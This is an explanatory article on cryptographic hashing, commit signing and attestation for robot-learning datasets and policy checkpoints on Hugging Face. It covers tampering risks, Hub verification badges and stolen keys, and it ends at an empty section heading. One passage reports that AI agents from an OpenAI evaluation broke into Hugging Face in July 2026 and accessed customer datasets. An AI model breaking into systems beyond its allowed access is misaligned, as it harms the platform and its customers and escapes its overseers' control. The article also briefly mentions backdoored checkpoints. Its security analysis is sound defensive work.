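# Cryptographic signing and attestation for robot datasets and policy checkpoints

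## What is there to sign between a robot demonstration and a running policy?

In robot learning, cryptographic signing and attestation are ways to check where training data and trained models came from and whether anyone changed them on the way. Many robot arms now run on a policy, a trained model that turns camera images, joint positions and often a written instruction into movements. Developers train a policy on demonstrations, also called episodes, which are recorded performances of a task, usually with a person steering the robot. They save the result as a checkpoint, a set of files containing the model's weights, its configuration and the statistics used to scale its inputs and outputs. People share both datasets and checkpoints on hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone with an account can publish.

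Software distributors have signed their releases for decades, and some camera makers now sell cameras that sign photographs. Robot learning can borrow from both, but before a policy runs on a robot, its training data may have passed through hundreds of contributors, a few curators and a trainer who have never met one another.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestations

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short, fixed-length value called the file's content hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Computing a digest requires no secret, so anyone who alters a file can also compute its new digest.

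Digital signatures add a secret key to hashing. A signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public one. For a file m with digest H(m), the signer computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)). A recipient who holds a file m′ runs Verify(public key, H(m′), s), which returns yes or no. A yes means m′ has the same bytes as m and whoever made s held the private key.

Suppose a contributor records a robot picking up a cube, and the dataset includes a text file, tasks.jsonl, with the label "Grab the black cube". Using OpenSSL, a free cryptography program, the contributor signs the file with the first command below, and a downloader checks the signature with the second.

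```
openssl dgst -sha256 -sign private.pem -out tasks.sig tasks.jsonl
openssl dgst -sha256 -verify public.pem -signature tasks.sig tasks.jsonl
```

If someone has changed "black" to "white" in between, the digest differs and the check fails. But an attacker who can replace the label may also be able to replace public.pem, sign the edited file with a new key, and make the check succeed. So the downloader needs a reason to believe that the key is the contributor's. A certificate provides that reason. It is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a named person, organization or account. The downloader now has to trust the authority, which is easier than getting a key in person from every contributor.

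An attestation is a signed claim about an artifact or a device. There is an example on the download page of *Physlint*, a program that checks robot datasets for faults. The source archive for version 0.3.2 has a SHA-256 digest that begins f2a2b1f3, and an attestation ties that digest to a named publisher. GitHub Actions, an automated build service, signed the attestation. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, verified it on September 7, 2026, and the page links to a transparency log, a public record of signing events. A user can confirm from this that the archive is the one the publisher released, but not that the program works.

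People easily confuse three questions about robot data and policies: whether the bytes are unchanged, who vouches for them, and whether they are true or, for a policy, safe. Comparing digests shows whether the bytes have changed, provided the reference digest arrived by a route an attacker could not tamper with. A signature with a certificate links the bytes to a named signer. Neither procedure checks the content. A contributor can validly sign a video of a red cube with the label "black", and a trainer can validly sign a checkpoint with a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

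### From the robot to the dataset

Thousands of contributors record with LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for robot learning. In teleoperation, a person moves a "leader" arm by hand, and the software reads the arm's joint positions and writes them to a "follower" arm, which copies the motion (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, *LeRobot*, 2026). The SO-100 and SO-101 arms, which account for more than half of the contributed datasets, cost about €225.

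The recording computer collects the camera frames, the follower robot's state and the commanded actions. In the sample command in Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* documentation, the camera is whichever video device the computer lists as number 0, the robot's identifier is a name the user types in, and one label covers all five episodes. The contributor can get any of these wrong or make them up. An intruder on the recording computer could substitute another video stream, and the software would encode it as usual. A camera could sign its own frames before they reach the computer, but an ordinary webcam does not.

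Robot datasets can also include episodes with no person at the controls. Of the 3,718 real-robot episodes in *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), only 600 are human demonstrations. Policies controlled the robot in the other 3,118, and 2,288 of those are failures. Each episode has fields that record its outcome, whether a human or which type of policy was in control, and the checkpoint under test. A trainer who wants to leave out failures or policy-generated motion depends on those fields, which anyone with write access to the dataset can edit.

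The computer then encodes the frames as MP4 video and writes the numbers to tables in Parquet, a compact file format. Version 3.0 of the LeRobot format arranges the video and tables as follows.

| Part of the dataset | What it holds | What an edit there could do |
|---|---|---|
| meta/info.json | Schema, frame rate, format version, paths to the other files | Point the loader to different data |
| meta/stats.json | Mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each feature | Rescale every state and action in training |
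| meta/tasks.jsonl | Task descriptions with numeric IDs | Attach a different instruction to the same motion |
| meta/episodes/ | Length, task and offsets of each episode | Shift where an episode starts, or pair it with another's video |
| data/ | States, actions and timestamps, frame by frame | Change the motion that the policy learns |
| videos/ | MP4 files for each camera | Change the scene that the policy sees |

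A signature over the videos alone would protect very little, because an attacker could leave every frame unchanged and alter a few numbers in stats.json.

A single demonstration also has no file of its own in this layout. Many episodes share each Parquet and MP4 file, and the software finds a particular episode by its offsets in the metadata. Contributors can sign the whole dataset, but Hugging Face notes in its introduction to LeRobot that the library includes tools for deleting episodes and splitting datasets. After any such edit, the old signature no longer matches the data. Converting a dataset from the older version 2.1, which kept one file per episode, also breaks the signature because it creates new files, even though the demonstrations are the same. Anyone who wanted a signature to follow one episode through these changes would have to sign its rows and video frames separately.

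LeRobot buffers data while it records, and the Parquet files stay incomplete until the program calls `finalize`. The finished dataset can't be signed until then, and by that point the recording computer has handled everything in it. The documented layout includes no signature file.

### From the hub to the robot

Once the contributor uploads the files, the hub's operator or an intruder in its systems could replace them. Someone who steals the contributor's access token could also publish new files under the contributor's name.

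The number of people publishing robot datasets has grown quickly. In September 2025, Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 public datasets in the LeRobot format, from over 2,200 individual contributors. Hugging Face (2026) reports that robotics datasets of all formats on its hub rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey published in October, puts the number of LeRobot-format datasets alone in the tens of thousands. *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures, gives fifteenfold growth in robotics datasets over the past year, but no total.

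Large policies are rarely trained on just one of these datasets. Curators first merge many of them, and often edit the data in the process. The curators of *community dataset v1*, a collection of 128 datasets from 55 contributors, edited the task descriptions by hand. This probably improved the labels, but a contributor's signature over the original labels would not cover the new ones. *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* holds 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors. ("v3" here means the third release; the files are in the older layout.) Its curators started with 851 datasets and kept 791, but the causes they list account for at most 35 of the 60 removals. The download command on the collection's page fetches the first release instead of the third. Checking the download against a published digest would reveal this error immediately.

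Redistributors add further copies. Sharpa, a maker of robot hands, released recordings of paper-airplane folding as 46 separate datasets. An uploader merged them into *Robotic Origami Challenge*, renumbering the data but not re-encoding the video, and the same description appears under a second account. Even if Sharpa had published digests, they would not match the renumbered tables. Research groups use such copies. *PhysicsLENS* (2026), a test of video-generating models, took frames from a version of the AgiBot World Alpha dataset that another account had converted and uploaded. Its source list labels the copy as unofficial and also includes the official release.

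The trainer then chooses what goes into the mixture. *MolmoAct2* (2026) drew on 1,222 public LeRobot datasets by 377 users for its robot model. The developers checked that the files were well formed, removed recordings of policy evaluations, checked licenses and software versions, and applied a threshold to an automatic quality score averaged over three sampled episodes per dataset. These are sensible filters against bad data, but none of them verifies who a user is or whether a dataset has changed since its upload.

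Naming the sources afterwards does not identify the bytes either. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) took in 158,927 records from AgiBot World, which reports more than a million trajectories, and 123,489 from RoboMIND 2.0, which reports over 310,000, then filtered them further before training. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents a model for judging whether a robot has succeeded at its task, did not tie its download to a complete revision of the source repository. This limits byte-for-byte reconstruction of the training inputs, and recording the revision at the time would have taken almost no effort. Trainers can also stream data from the hub without keeping a copy, and if they don't record the revision, they may have nothing left to hash. LeRobot can also vary the brightness, color and sharpness of frames during training, so even an exact copy of the dataset may differ from what the policy saw.

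Some policies have a simpler history. Cadene and colleagues point out that ACT, a small single-task model that accounts for the most LeRobot uploads, can work well after as few as 50 demonstrations. One person can record those in a single place, and that person's signature would then establish most of the policy's origin. Establishing the origin of a policy trained on the work of 377 strangers takes a record of every input and every edit.

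Training produces a checkpoint, which the trainer can sign as a unit using the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS). Others may then modify it. For example, NVIDIA has added its open robot model GR00T 1.7 to LeRobot, and a robot owner can download a base model like this and fine-tune it (train it further) on local demonstrations. Fine-tuning produces new weights, which the base model's signature does not cover. Across all kinds of models on its hub, Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress, adapt and republish other people's models. Most of these are not robot models, but a robot owner who downloads a compressed policy from a stranger is in the same position as the hub's other users.

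Even with the right checkpoint, a robot may receive actions that the policy did not produce. In tests by Cadene and colleagues, the 3.5-billion-parameter policy π₀ could not finish one prediction within five seconds on a 2021 laptop, while a desktop graphics card took about a fifth of a second. LeRobot therefore lets the policy run on a remote server, which sends short sequences of actions to the robot over a network. Anyone who controls the server, or an unprotected connection to it, could send different actions while the checkpoint on disk still matched its signature.

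### The other kind of integrity

In cryptography, integrity means that nobody has changed the bytes, but makers of data-quality tools use the word to mean that recordings have no technical faults. *Calibra v0.7.1*, a forum announcement of one such tool, lists dropped frames, frozen or blurry cameras, jerky motion and unusually short episodes under "dataset integrity". *Physlint* has 32 rules that check for problems such as missing values, gaps in timestamps, frozen or black video and duplicate episodes. In a survey of ten public datasets in the version 3.0 format, five passed its default rules. Its developers state that it does not assess safety, calibration or task success.

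An invented recording with regular timestamps and moving images would pass such checks, and a genuine one can fail them. A forum user ran Calibra on six public datasets, and it reported at least one "critical" finding about motion in each. A policy trained on one of those datasets had succeeded in 83% of 500 evaluation episodes. The camera checks did not run because that version could not yet read video-backed datasets, and the output file did not show that they had been skipped.

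These tools help check whether a recording is true, which signatures cannot do. In the same test, a measure of sudden jerks came to 0.64% for human demonstrations of a simulated insertion task and 24.9% for scripted ones. A high rate in a dataset labelled as human would be a reason to question the label, though a forger could smooth the motion. The user also described a fault worth checking for, an offset of about 17 degrees between the leader's and the follower's readings of one joint, which put the gripper about 6 centimeters off. Training looked normal because the policy learned the offset. Signatures would not have revealed the fault either, because an honest owner could have signed every file from that robot.

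## What does a content hash prove about a robot dataset or checkpoint?

If a trainer records the SHA-256 digest of a dataset file today and computes the same value from a download next year, the two files have the same bytes. The trainer can conclude this without trusting the contributor, the hub or the network, but the recorded digest must be the right one and must cover everything that affects training.

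### How hard it is to forge a match

SHA-256 pads a file, cuts it into 64-byte blocks and mixes them one after another into a 256-bit state. The final state is the digest. Changing one bit of a recorded gripper command changes about half of the digest's bits, so an attacker cannot approach a chosen digest through small edits.

To replace a file that someone else has published, an attacker needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest as the existing one. With an ideal 256-bit hash this takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. (SHA-256 gives somewhat less protection for very long files, but the attack remains far out of reach.)

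A dishonest contributor has an easier task because they can choose both files. They need only a collision, which is any two files with the same digest. They could then show a reviewer a harmless recording and later serve a harmful one under the same digest. Among q random digests, the chance that some pair matches is about q²/2²⁵⁷, so finding a collision takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine that computed 10¹⁸ digests per second would need about ten trillion years.

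Git, the version-control system that the Hugging Face Hub uses, normally identifies its contents with the older hash function SHA-1. A SHA-1 digest has 160 bits, written as 40 hexadecimal digits. Finding a collision should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produced one in 2017 with about 2⁶³. Git now detects files made with the known technique, and nobody has published a practical way to find a second preimage. Still, a SHA-1 Git identifier gives weaker protection against a dishonest contributor than a SHA-256 digest.

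### One fingerprint for a whole repository

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces many files to one digest. For four files a, b, c and d, with ‖ meaning that one value follows another, the calculation is:

```
left  = H( H(a) ‖ H(b) )
right = H( H(c) ‖ H(d) )
root  = H( left ‖ right )
```

Changing any file changes the root. Someone who already has the root can also check file c without downloading the others. They need only H(d) and the value "left" to recompute the root from c. In a tree of a million files, such a proof takes 20 hashes.

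Git builds its tree from the folders in a repository. Each file has an identifier computed from its content, and each folder's identifier covers the names and identifiers of everything in it. A commit is a saved version of the repository, and its identifier covers the top folder, the previous commit, the author's name and the message. One 40-digit commit identifier therefore fixes every file in that version and the history before it.

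Videos and weights are too large to keep in git, so the Hugging Face Hub puts a small pointer file in the repository and stores the content in a separate system, Xet, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains. The pointer includes the SHA-256 digest and size of the real file, and the Hub adds a Xet hash, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*.

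Xet saves space by storing repeated data only once. Denis (2025), in *XET*, specifies how it computes a file's hash:

1. The software runs through the file and makes a cut wherever 16 chosen bits of a running checksum are all zero. This gives chunks of about 64 KiB, with a maximum of 128 KiB.
2. It hashes each chunk with BLAKE3, a fast function with 256-bit digests.
3. It groups neighboring hashes, up to nine at a time, and hashes each group together with the sizes of its members. It repeats this until one hash remains.
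4. It hashes that value once more to get the file hash.

The BLAKE3 keys used here are constants published in the specification, so they don't authenticate anyone. They prevent the hash of a chunk from being mistaken for the hash of a group.

Chunk boundaries depend on the file's content, so inserting a few bytes near the start leaves most later chunks unchanged. A 20 GB file has 312,500 chunks, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, and an uploader sends only the new chunks. Since the Hub shares chunks across repositories, a hash collision could put one user's bytes into another user's file. Denis requires at least 128 bits of collision resistance, which SHA-1 would not provide.

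| Identifier on the Hub | Hash function | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit | SHA-1 | All file names, small files and pointers, and the earlier history |
| Digest in a pointer file | SHA-256 | Every byte of one large file |
| Xet file hash | BLAKE3, in a tree | The same bytes, by way of their chunks |
| Xet chunk hash | BLAKE3 | About 64 KiB of a file |

### Branches, tags and commits

A program that downloads from the Hub can specify which revision it wants. If it specifies the branch "main", it gets whatever the owner uploaded last. The owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's access token, can also move a tag such as "v1.0.0" to a different commit. Only the full commit identifier always refers to the same files. For this reason, rule *B615* in Bandit, a security checker for Python code, flags downloads that specify a branch, a version tag or no revision at all.

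The loading and streaming examples in Hugging Face's LeRobot documentation don't specify a revision. When no revision is specified, LeRobot chooses a tag named after a version of its own software or data format. In a 2024 GitHub discussion, a maintainer told a user that the program now selected "v1.4" automatically. LeRobot's *Fix datasets missing versions (#318)* describes an upload script that attaches the current version's tag to each new dataset. BEHAVIOR's *lerobot dataset*, a LeRobot-based loader for a Stanford benchmark of household tasks, follows the same rule.

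These tags stop a program from loading a format it cannot read, but they do not identify the exact contents of a dataset. If an owner corrects a label in a version 3.0 dataset, the format is still version 3.0, so the owner must either move the tag or leave users who load the default version with the old label. If the owner moves the tag, two labs that run the same training script a month apart can train on different demonstrations without noticing.

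Pinning the commit avoids this, and takes one argument:

```
LeRobotDataset("lab/cube-stacking", revision="<40-digit commit identifier>")
```

A trainer who downloads from a branch can still record which commit they received. According to a forum answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, Hugging Face's function for downloading a whole repository looks up the branch's current commit once, then takes every file from that commit. The trainer can save the commit's hash with the checkpoint, and should also keep a copy of the data because the owner may delete the repository.

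### Changing one episode out of fifty

Suppose a dataset in the version 3.0 format holds 50 episodes, each 20 seconds long at 30 frames per second. Its 30,000 rows of states and actions are stored in one Parquet file, and the video from its only camera is stored in one 200 MB file. Someone changes the gripper commands in episode 17, which occupies 600 of the rows.

The Parquet file has a new SHA-256 digest, so its pointer and the commit identifier change too. The video's digest stays the same. A trainer who compares digests can tell that the Parquet file changed, but not which episode. With an old copy of the file, they can compare the rows and find the edit. If they kept only the old digest, they have to treat all 50 episodes as suspect.

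A lab that wants only episode 17 must download the entire 200 MB video file that contains it to check the file against the published SHA-256 digest, although the episode takes up about 4 MB. The lab must also check the metadata, since a genuine video with the wrong offsets yields a different episode. The older version 2.1 layout made this easier because each episode had its own files.

Xet's chunks are smaller, but their boundaries do not line up with episodes either. Roughly 60 of the video's 3,000 or so chunks contain parts of episode 17, and the first and last of these will usually include frames from neighboring episodes. A few dozen hashes from the tree would prove that one chunk belongs to the file. The proof would also show the chunk's position in the file, because each group's hash covers the sizes of its members.

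The publisher could solve the problem by hashing each episode separately, combining its rows in a fixed order with its encoded video frames and task description. A hash tree over the 50 digests would give the dataset a single root, and a lab could check episode 17 with six further hashes. If the calculation left out episode numbers, an episode's digest could also stay the same after a merge that doesn't re-encode the video, like the one that combined Sharpa's 46 paper-airplane datasets. The documented LeRobot format doesn't define such a digest.

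### Checking data before training on it

A digest of a whole video file is not much help when a trainer streams a dataset from the Hub. The trainer can compute the digest only after the last byte arrives, and by then the policy has already trained on the earlier frames. A trainer that skips between episodes may never receive the whole file.

Chunk hashes could solve this by letting a reader check each 64 KiB chunk before using it, but Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* does not provide them. Xet packs chunks into containers of up to 64 MiB, called xorbs. When a program requests part of a file, the server returns the hash of each container, the range of chunks to take from it and their expected length after decompression. The container's hash covers all of its chunks, often about a thousand, so a reader who receives only four cannot recompute it. The reader cannot fetch the rest either, because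 the download link works only for the listed bytes.

The protocol requires the reader to check the length. This catches an incomplete download, but it would miss a chunk if someone had changed the pixels and kept the length the same. Denis's 2026 revision of *XET* recommends that programs verify hashes "when possible", but this often isn't possible for a partial read. Encryption still protects the data from others on the network, so the remaining risk comes from the storage servers and the companies that deliver their content.

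A trainer can reduce the risk by downloading and verifying the small files that hold the task descriptions, episode offsets and normalization statistics before training starts. If the program reads each video file from beginning to end, it can also compute the file's digest as it reads, and the trainer can discard the checkpoint if a digest is wrong. Discarding a checkpoint could waste days of computing, so for a long training run it is safer to download and verify everything first.

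### What hashing costs

Hashing time grows in proportion to file size. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate that an ordinary processor needs several minutes to compute the SHA-256 digest of a 100 GB model, and 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each. These estimates are somewhat inconsistent, since the second implies only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

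Either speed is fast enough to hash current robot policies each time the robot starts. At two bytes per parameter, the policy π₀ occupies about 7 GB and would take between 3 and 20 seconds to hash.

Much larger models may need a faster hashing method. SHA-256 must process a file's blocks in order, which leaves most of a graphics processor (GPU) idle. Spoczynski and Melara therefore divide a model into pieces, hash them in parallel on the GPU and combine the results in a tree. The publisher has to supply the root of that tree, because it differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest.

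They write that this cuts the time for 100 GB from minutes to seconds, but their text gives no benchmark timings. By their figure, the connection to a GPU carries 32 GB per second, so 100 GB needs about three seconds just to arrive. They also mention a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is possible only for weights already in the GPU's memory.

They use the GPU for security as well as speed. If the main processor checks a model and then passes it on, an attacker with access to memory could change the weights in between. Similarly, their sample code for loading a model reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so someone could swap the file between the two steps. The code also marks the file as verified without comparing the digest with anything, unless the user supplies the signers' keys. A robot's software should read the checkpoint once, compare its digest with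 a recorded value and load those same bytes.

### Where the reference digest comes from

A digest downloaded from the same server as the checkpoint gives no protection against that server, because whoever controls it can replace both. With Xet, the Hugging Face Hub returns the hash when a program requests the file, as *Getting a File ID from the Hugging Face Hub* describes, and the program then uses that hash to request the content.

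The same limit applies to a command that hanouticelina (2025) proposed for Hugging Face's software to compare downloaded files with the checksums on the Hub. It helps find a damaged disk or an accidental edit. If an intruder had changed both the file and the checksum on the Hub before the download, the comparison would still succeed.

A commit identifier that the trainer recorded earlier is a better reference, but only if some program recomputes the hashes that lead from it to the files. Git does this. After cloning a repository with its large files, a user can run three commands:

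```
git rev-parse HEAD
git fsck --full
git lfs fsck
```

The first command prints the commit identifier, which the user compares with the recorded one. The second recomputes git's own identifiers, and the third checks the large files against the SHA-256 digests in their pointers.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face over several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). There are no reports that they altered stored models or datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said it had checked its software packages and found them clean. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026),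 the intruders accessed five customer datasets, apparently related to the evaluation, and affected no others.

These findings come from Hugging Face's own investigation. A lab that had recorded its datasets' digests before July 9, the first day in the timeline, could check for itself that its files had not changed, but other labs have to rely on that investigation.

Publishers could make this easier by printing a digest in the paper that introduces a dataset or policy, or posting it on their own website. A single root hash takes 64 characters, however large the dataset. It is unclear how many major open robot datasets and policies have a digest published anywhere besides the hub that hosts them. Publishers can also put the digests in a signed manifest. A downloader who got the publisher's key from another source can safely accept that manifest even from a compromised server.

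## What does a signed commit prove about who uploaded the data?

Git lets contributors sign commits with their own keys. A downloader who knows a contributor's key can then confirm that the key's holder approved every file in the signed version. Few contributors of robot data seem to do this, although nearly all the uploads sampled below display a "Verified" badge on the Hub.

### Git accepts any author name

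*Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes three roles in a git upload. The author changes the files, the committer saves the changes as a commit, and the pusher sends the commit to a server. Often one person does all three, but only the pusher has to log in. The names and email addresses of the author and committer come from settings on the user's computer, and git does not check them.

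In an example from Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, anyone can commit a change under Elon Musk's name and email address, and GitHub will link it to his profile. The commit date is just as easy to fake, according to ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy*.

Anyone pushing to a repository needs permission to upload, even if they commit under a false name. But if several people can write to a dataset, one of them could add faulty episodes under a colleague's name.

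Attackers can also take credit for old work. GitHub assigns each commit to whichever account has registered the commit's email address. In about 50,000 important open-source projects, Holtgrave and colleagues found 573,043 addresses that an attacker could claim to acquire someone else's record of contributions. This could fool a curator who judges contributors by their history. The study covered GitHub, and it is unclear whether the Hugging Face Hub has the same weakness.

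### From the signature to the video files

Git usually signs with GPG, a free program for managing keys and signatures. When a contributor adds the option `-S` to the `git commit` command, GPG signs the text of the commit, which looks roughly like this:

```
tree 9c1f...      (identifier of the top folder)
parent 77ab...    (identifier of the previous commit)
author Mia Chen <mia@lab.example> 1788220800 +0200
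committer Mia Chen <mia@lab.example> 1788220800 +0200

Add 50 cube-stacking episodes
```

Git stores the signature inside the commit, and the signature covers a large file only through its pointer file. When one commit on Hugging Face replaced a LeRobot zip archive, git recorded only a new SHA-256 digest and a new size of 452,544 bytes, up from 452,439.

The signature therefore covers a video through two SHA-1 identifiers, the top folder's and the pointer file's, and then the video's SHA-256 digest. SHA-1's weakness would matter if a dishonest contributor made two files with the same SHA-1 identifier and got a curator to sign a commit containing one of them, because the signature would also be valid with the other in its place. But the known collision technique produces random-looking bytes that would not fit in a pointer file, which has only a few lines in a strict format, and stealing a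 key or a password is much easier.

The signed text also doesn't name the repository or the branch, so anyone can copy a signed commit into another repository and the signature stays valid. An intruder could move a dataset's main branch back to an older signed version, perhaps one with wrong labels that the contributor has since corrected.

*Signed git pushes* describes a separate Git feature for verifying who uploaded a commit. The pusher signs a statement that they meant to send these commits to this branch of this repository on this server, and the server can add the statement to a public log. The server's operator has to turn the feature on, and most public hosts have not.

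### What the Hub checks

The Hub marks a commit "Verified" if it has a signature that the Hub could check, and "Unverified" if it has a signature that the Hub could not check. A commit without a signature has no status.

To get the badge for their own signature, a contributor creates a GPG key pair and uploads the public key to their Hugging Face account. The key must contain the account's email address, which the contributor must have confirmed. The badge connects the commit to an account whose owner could read mail at that address when they confirmed it. Nobody has to show an identity document, and an address can belong to a whole lab or to a person using a false name.

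### Why nearly every robot upload has a badge

Most people who share robot data never run `git commit`. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a single command that records a dataset and uploads it. The command relies on the company's Python library, which has been able to send commits over the web without git since June 2022. Version 1.0 removed the library's older git-based class, according to *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025).

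These web uploads don't appear to have a field for a contributor's signature. Hugging Face's *Interface*, a 2025 reference page for the JavaScript version of the library, lists a title, a description, the file changes and the login credentials among the fields for a commit, but no signature. Hugging Face's data format for these requests has no signature field either. GitHub's equivalent has one, and GitHub adds the contributor's signature to the commit it creates.

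Even so, the badge is almost everywhere. The table counts the commits listed for five LeRobot repositories, which are a small convenience sample and not the five most popular.

| Repository | Commits listed | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy by Hugging Face staff | 8 | 8 |
| Dataset by Hugging Face staff | 9 | 9 |
| Dataset by cadene, aliberts and alexandersoare on Hugging Face | 49 | 48 |
| Dataset by raihanfsti on Hugging Face | 5 | 5 |
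| Dataset by WhitneyDesignLabs on Hugging Face | 8 | 8 |

Of the 79 commits, 78 have the badge. Most have a default title from the upload library, such as "Upload folder using huggingface_hub". The one without a badge is titled "Cleanup files", so someone may have pushed it with git without signing it.

The Hub most likely signs web uploads with a key of its own. Hugging Face does not seem to have documented this, but the badges would be hard to explain otherwise, and the timing fits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits made to models on the Hub in 2023. Only about 1,240 were signed, and the Hub accepted 296 of those signatures as valid. By April 2024, uploads to a LeRobot repository on Hugging Face already had badges. Four commits in another Hugging Face repository have none, although three of them came through the same library, and they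 may have been made before the Hub began signing uploads.

If this is right, the badge on a typical robot dataset means that someone logged in to the account and the Hub accepted the upload. That is useful to know, but the Hub could record it without a signature. The badge also doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the Hub's signing key.

A downloader can test the explanation by cloning several repositories with git and running this command in each:

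```
git log --format="%h %an %G? %GK"
```

It prints each commit's short identifier, its author's name, the result of the signature check and the ID of the signing key. If commits by unrelated users all have the same key ID, the key belongs to the platform.

*Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) applied the same idea to 5.87 billion public commits from many hosts. About 17.6% were signed, but GitHub uses a single key to sign edits made on its website, and that key's signatures appeared on commits under 30.4 million author names. Of 62.6 million authors, 50.3% had only platform signatures, and 0.74% had signed with a personal key.

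### Getting contributors to sign

A LeRobot user who wants to sign a commit can turn off the automatic upload, copy the finished dataset into a git clone of the repository, commit it with `-S` and push it. This takes a few extra minutes, and the user also has to set up and protect a key.

Few software developers sign their commits. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of 399,520 commits, after excluding those made by bots or through the website. In the projects that Holtgrave and colleagues studied, 95.4% of users had never signed a commit. People who contribute robot data probably sign no more often, since many are hobbyists and their usual tool does not offer signing.

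Requiring signatures gets most files signed. Maven Central, the main source of Java packages, has required them since 2005, and *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* reports signatures on 97.1% of Maven's files in 2023. The three registries where signing was optional, including Hugging Face, were all below 2%. But only 72.9% of Maven's signatures were valid, and most of the rest failed because public keys had expired or were missing. On Docker Hub, where a dedicated tool creates the signatures, all of them were valid. If Hugging Face wanted signed demonstrations, the best approach would probably be to have `lerobot-record` create the key and sign automatically.

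### Finding the contributor's key

A downloader can check a signature without relying on the Hub's badge by running `git verify-commit`, which needs the contributor's public key. GitHub and GitLab publish each user's key at a fixed web address. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked Hugging Face to do the same because the local command and the website gave different results for the same commits. Staff replied that the feature did not exist and that they had no date for it.

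Researchers had the same trouble in 2024. For *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, they searched public key servers for Hugging Face users' keys but found few. The company's engineers declined their request for access, so they had to rely on the badges and could not find out why three-quarters of the signatures had failed.

This does not appear to have changed. The September 2026 version of Hugging Face's signing guide explains how to upload a public key but gives no address where others can download it.

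A key from a public server may also belong to an impostor. GPG reports a good signature from any key the downloader has imported, and the sample output in Git's documentation includes the warning "There is no indication that the signature belongs to the owner." Slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, list better ways to get a key, such as asking the developer directly or using a key server that verifies addresses. A robotics lab could print its key's fingerprint, a digest of the public key, in the paper that introduces a dataset.

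### Stolen tokens and stolen keys

Uploading through the Python library requires a login, usually with an access token stored on the contributor's computer. If the Hub signs web uploads itself, files that a thief publishes with a stolen token get the same badge as the contributor's own. Someone who takes over the whole account could also add a new GPG key and sign commits with it.

A personal key helps here if the contributor keeps the private key somewhere else, for example on a hardware device, and the downloader already knows the public key. The downloader would see that the new commits lack the usual signature, whatever badge the Hub displays.

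Since June 2026, automated build systems have been able to publish to the Hub without a stored token, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Labs that release policies through these systems no longer need to store a token that could be stolen, but most demonstrations come from a computer next to a robot rather than a build system.

A thief who copies the GPG key itself can sign anything in the contributor's name, but still needs permission to push it to the contributor's repository. The contributor can revoke the key, but then somebody has to decide which of its existing signatures to still trust. Commit dates do not help, because the thief can backdate commits to before the theft.

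GitHub has changed how it treats commits whose signing key later expires or is revoked. GitHub's *Improved verification of historic Git commit signatures* (2022) describes the earlier rule, which kept old commits "Verified" after a key expired or was retired, but not if the owner had revoked it as compromised. GitHub now checks each signature once, when the commit arrives, and keeps the result permanently. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the status survives a later revocation, so commits signed by someone who stole the key can also stay "Verified". GitHub also records when it made the check, which gives investigators a date that the thief could not choose. Hugging Face's guide has no instructions for revoked or expired keys.

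A platform that signs commits for its users can also sign one it shouldn't. iter.ca describes a past flaw in Codespaces, GitHub's online programming service. Codespaces was supposed to sign a commit only if the author was the logged-in user, but its check could read a different author line from the one git reads. An attacker could therefore get GitHub's genuine signature on a commit under another person's name.

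### An account is not a person

Several people may also share one key. Mockus looked at 32,192 cases where one key had signed under two names that an existing database treated as different people. In 28% of them, the names or email addresses had something in common that suggested they belonged to one person. Mockus concluded that two people were using the same key in the other 72%.

In a robotics lab, ten operators may take turns at one leader arm while a single student uploads the results. That student's signature would be valid for all ten operators' demonstrations, and git has no field for who moved the arm. One person can also open several accounts with different email addresses. MolmoAct2 used data from 377 user accounts, but its developers could not tell how many people were behind them.

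A signature also doesn't show that the signer recorded the data. On Hugging Face, *so100_pick* is a robot dataset that one user converted from another user's recording and published under a new account. *SVLA SO100 Stacking (TsFile)* is a LeRobot dataset converted without its videos. Both name the original. The stacking dataset also gives the exact source commit, so a downloader can compare its numbers with the source.

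A dishonest uploader could leave out that note and sign the copy with their own key, and the signature would be valid. Hugging Face might be able to spot an exact copy, because its storage system recognizes chunks that appear in more than one repository. Re-encoding the video would produce new chunks, so someone would have to compare the images or the joint movements to find the original.

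## How does OpenSSF model signing work, and what does a valid signature prove?

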